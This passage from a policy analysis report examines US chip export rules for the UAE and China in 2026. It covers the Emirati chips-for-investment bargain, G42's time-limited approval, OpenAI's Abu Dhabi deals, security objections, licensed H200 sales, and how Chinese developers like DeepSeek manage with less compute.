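Sacks's argument is a good one against rescuing a failed developer, but it applies less to the lenders and landlords, who would suffer even if a rival took over the developer's customers. OpenAI later got a guarantee for the Ohio campus from Nvidia, which received near-exclusivity in return. A government would also have wanted something in return for its guarantee, and the Emirati deals show what a state can ask for.

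### Chips for capital in the Emirates

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI. The UAE would get access to advanced American chips, and it promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, the July 2026 export rule is consistent with that bargain, and chip access is subject to the UAE's renewed commitment to match its investments.

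At $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, matching the 5-gigawatt campus that the UAE plans in Abu Dhabi would cost $175 billion to $250 billion. It isn't clear whether buying shares in an American developer would count towards the promise.

The UAE's money was only one reason for the easier rules. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also cited the country's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. A poorer ally might have received some of the same treatment, but it couldn't have offered to pay for American data centres.

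Under the July rule, chips can go to the UAE without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user have approval. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists Emirati government agencies and eight American companies as approved, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI but not Anthropic. Approval for G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, and its subsidiary Core42 lasts only 270 days. It expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*.

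The expiry date matters to OpenAI because G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus and OpenAI is a partner in its first phase. The companies announced that phase in 2025 at one gigawatt, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. If G42 lost its approval, new chips for any part of the campus that G42 owned or used would need licences, even though OpenAI would still be on the list. Washington therefore keeps some power over the project after the buildings are finished.

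OpenAI already runs models on GPUs in Emirati data centres, as Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reports. This shows that the country has some operating capacity, but not how much of the campus is running.

Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026, which mostly create customers for this compute. The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations, the state fund Mubadala will use them to analyse investments, and the emirate's government will use AI to help officials check permit applications. The fourth agreement is a five-year plan with a G42 subsidiary to spread AI through Emirati government, business and education. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) notes that the official announcement gave no contract values.

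In separate funding talks, OpenAI wanted several Emirati funds, including MGX, to anchor a $30 billion round, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. The $30 billion would cover about two-thirds of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026, but it wouldn't pay for one complete gigawatt of computing capacity.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of Stargate's first investors and is a likely investor in OpenAI. It also has business before the Commerce Department, because the July rule provides for favourable review of its chip licence applications but does not exempt it from needing licences. This does not prove that Washington requires MGX to invest in OpenAI. MGX could want the shares simply because it expects them to rise.

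WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) quotes an OpenAI official as saying that the company's talks with the UAE began in 2023 with the question of whether there would be enough chips and energy. The UAE was then a possible backer of Altman's chip plants. It now has a role in data centres instead, which it can build without TSMC.

### Security objections and the replies

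Critics' oldest worry is that China will get chips sent to the Gulf, or access to them. G42 used to have close ties with Chinese companies, including Huawei. The company says it has cut those ties, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 after it agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Supporters of the deals also point out that American companies will use much of the capacity and can monitor it.

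At a large campus, physical theft is probably a smaller danger than remote use. A gigawatt of Rubin systems fills nearly 5,000 racks, and an operator would notice if many of them went missing. Remote use is harder to detect because a Chinese customer could rent through a company registered elsewhere. The November rule requires checks on who owns and controls each customer, but how well these checks work depends on how honestly the data centre answers. BIS approved G42 for only a short period, which suggests that it wants to see how the company behaves before trusting it for longer.

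War is a more immediate risk. ExxonMobil and Chevron feared new American attacks on Iran and Iranian retaliation, so they cancelled their executives' trips to the oil conference that Altman attended. Damaged accelerators would be very hard to replace during a shortage. OpenAI can limit this risk by keeping most of its capacity elsewhere, but the UAE can't do the same with its own campus.

Another reply to the critics is that the UAE would buy Chinese chips if it couldn't get American ones. That argument was weak in 2026, because Chinese chipmakers couldn't make enough chips even for Chinese developers, but it will grow stronger if they expand production.

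Gulf investors can also gain influence over a developer that builds nothing in the region. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf investment because it was hard to stay at the frontier without it. He admitted that the prospect of money in future rounds would give the investors some soft power. This is a real drawback even if they hold no votes, because a company that expects to ask them for more money has a reason to avoid offending them.

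### What Chinese developers can buy

After years of US restrictions on Chinese developers' access to compute, President Trump agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell its older H200 chips, and AMD its MI325X, to approved Chinese buyers. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that chip companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security approved 879,868. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the approved chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts, a little more than the largest AI data centre now operating.

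Few of the licensed chips arrived at first. The records still marked the orders as not shipped, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that deliveries had been minimal. China's government had also blocked imports for a time, according to Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. Sales seem to have picked up later, since dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) puts Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in one quarter. At a roughly guessed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per H200, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

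Even these sales were controversial in Washington. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, found that BIS had approved sales of 272,000 chips to four companies that are now on a Pentagon list of firms linked to China's military. The Pentagon added three of them to the current list only after the approvals. The list also doesn't ban exports by itself, so the approvals weren't necessarily unlawful.

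Renting abroad was the main alternative, but BIS had already begun to restrict it before November. It refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million accelerators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have needed about 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than all the chips BIS approved for China itself.

Domestic chips fill part of the gap. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has roughly 80% of the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Chinese foundries make such chips without EUV machines, which the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship to China. They can print fine patterns by exposing each layer several times with older machines, but this takes longer and causes more faults. US controls on HBM limit supply further. Alibaba and Tencent expect domestic chipmakers to produce advanced AI chips at scale only in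 2027 or 2028, according to Head Topics' *US Approves Nvidia and AMD GPU Sales to Chinese Military-Linked Entities*.

### What Chinese models show about working with less

DeepSeek is the best-known example of doing more with fewer chips. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with earlier US controls. DeepSeek estimated that the final training cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Its engineers saved compute by activating only a small part of the model for each token and using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic.

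The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, so it shows that an efficient final run can be cheap but not that a company could have developed V3 from nothing for that price.

Chinese researchers say the shortage is holding back their work. In its paper on V3.2, a year later, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while American rivals could devote far more to research. Anthropic's accounts for the same half-year fit his description of American rivals. About two-thirds of its compute spending went to research and internal use.

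The best open models, many of them Chinese, lag only slightly behind the leading models, for more than one reason. Chinese developers can learn from what leading developers publish, and some may have trained on the outputs of American models. They have also rented chips abroad and used some they bought before export controls tightened. Their results therefore don't show how well a developer would do with domestic chips alone.

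The new limit on remote access will be a stricter test. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts because of it, but he also plans to make Alibaba's largest investment in AI infrastructure once domestic chips are good enough. Nvidia has argued that selling to China serves American security. The common version of that argument is that controls create a market for Nvidia's Chinese rivals, and Wu's plan gives it some support. But the Chinese government blocked H200 imports even when the US government allowed them, so Huawei would probably have had a protected market even without American controls.
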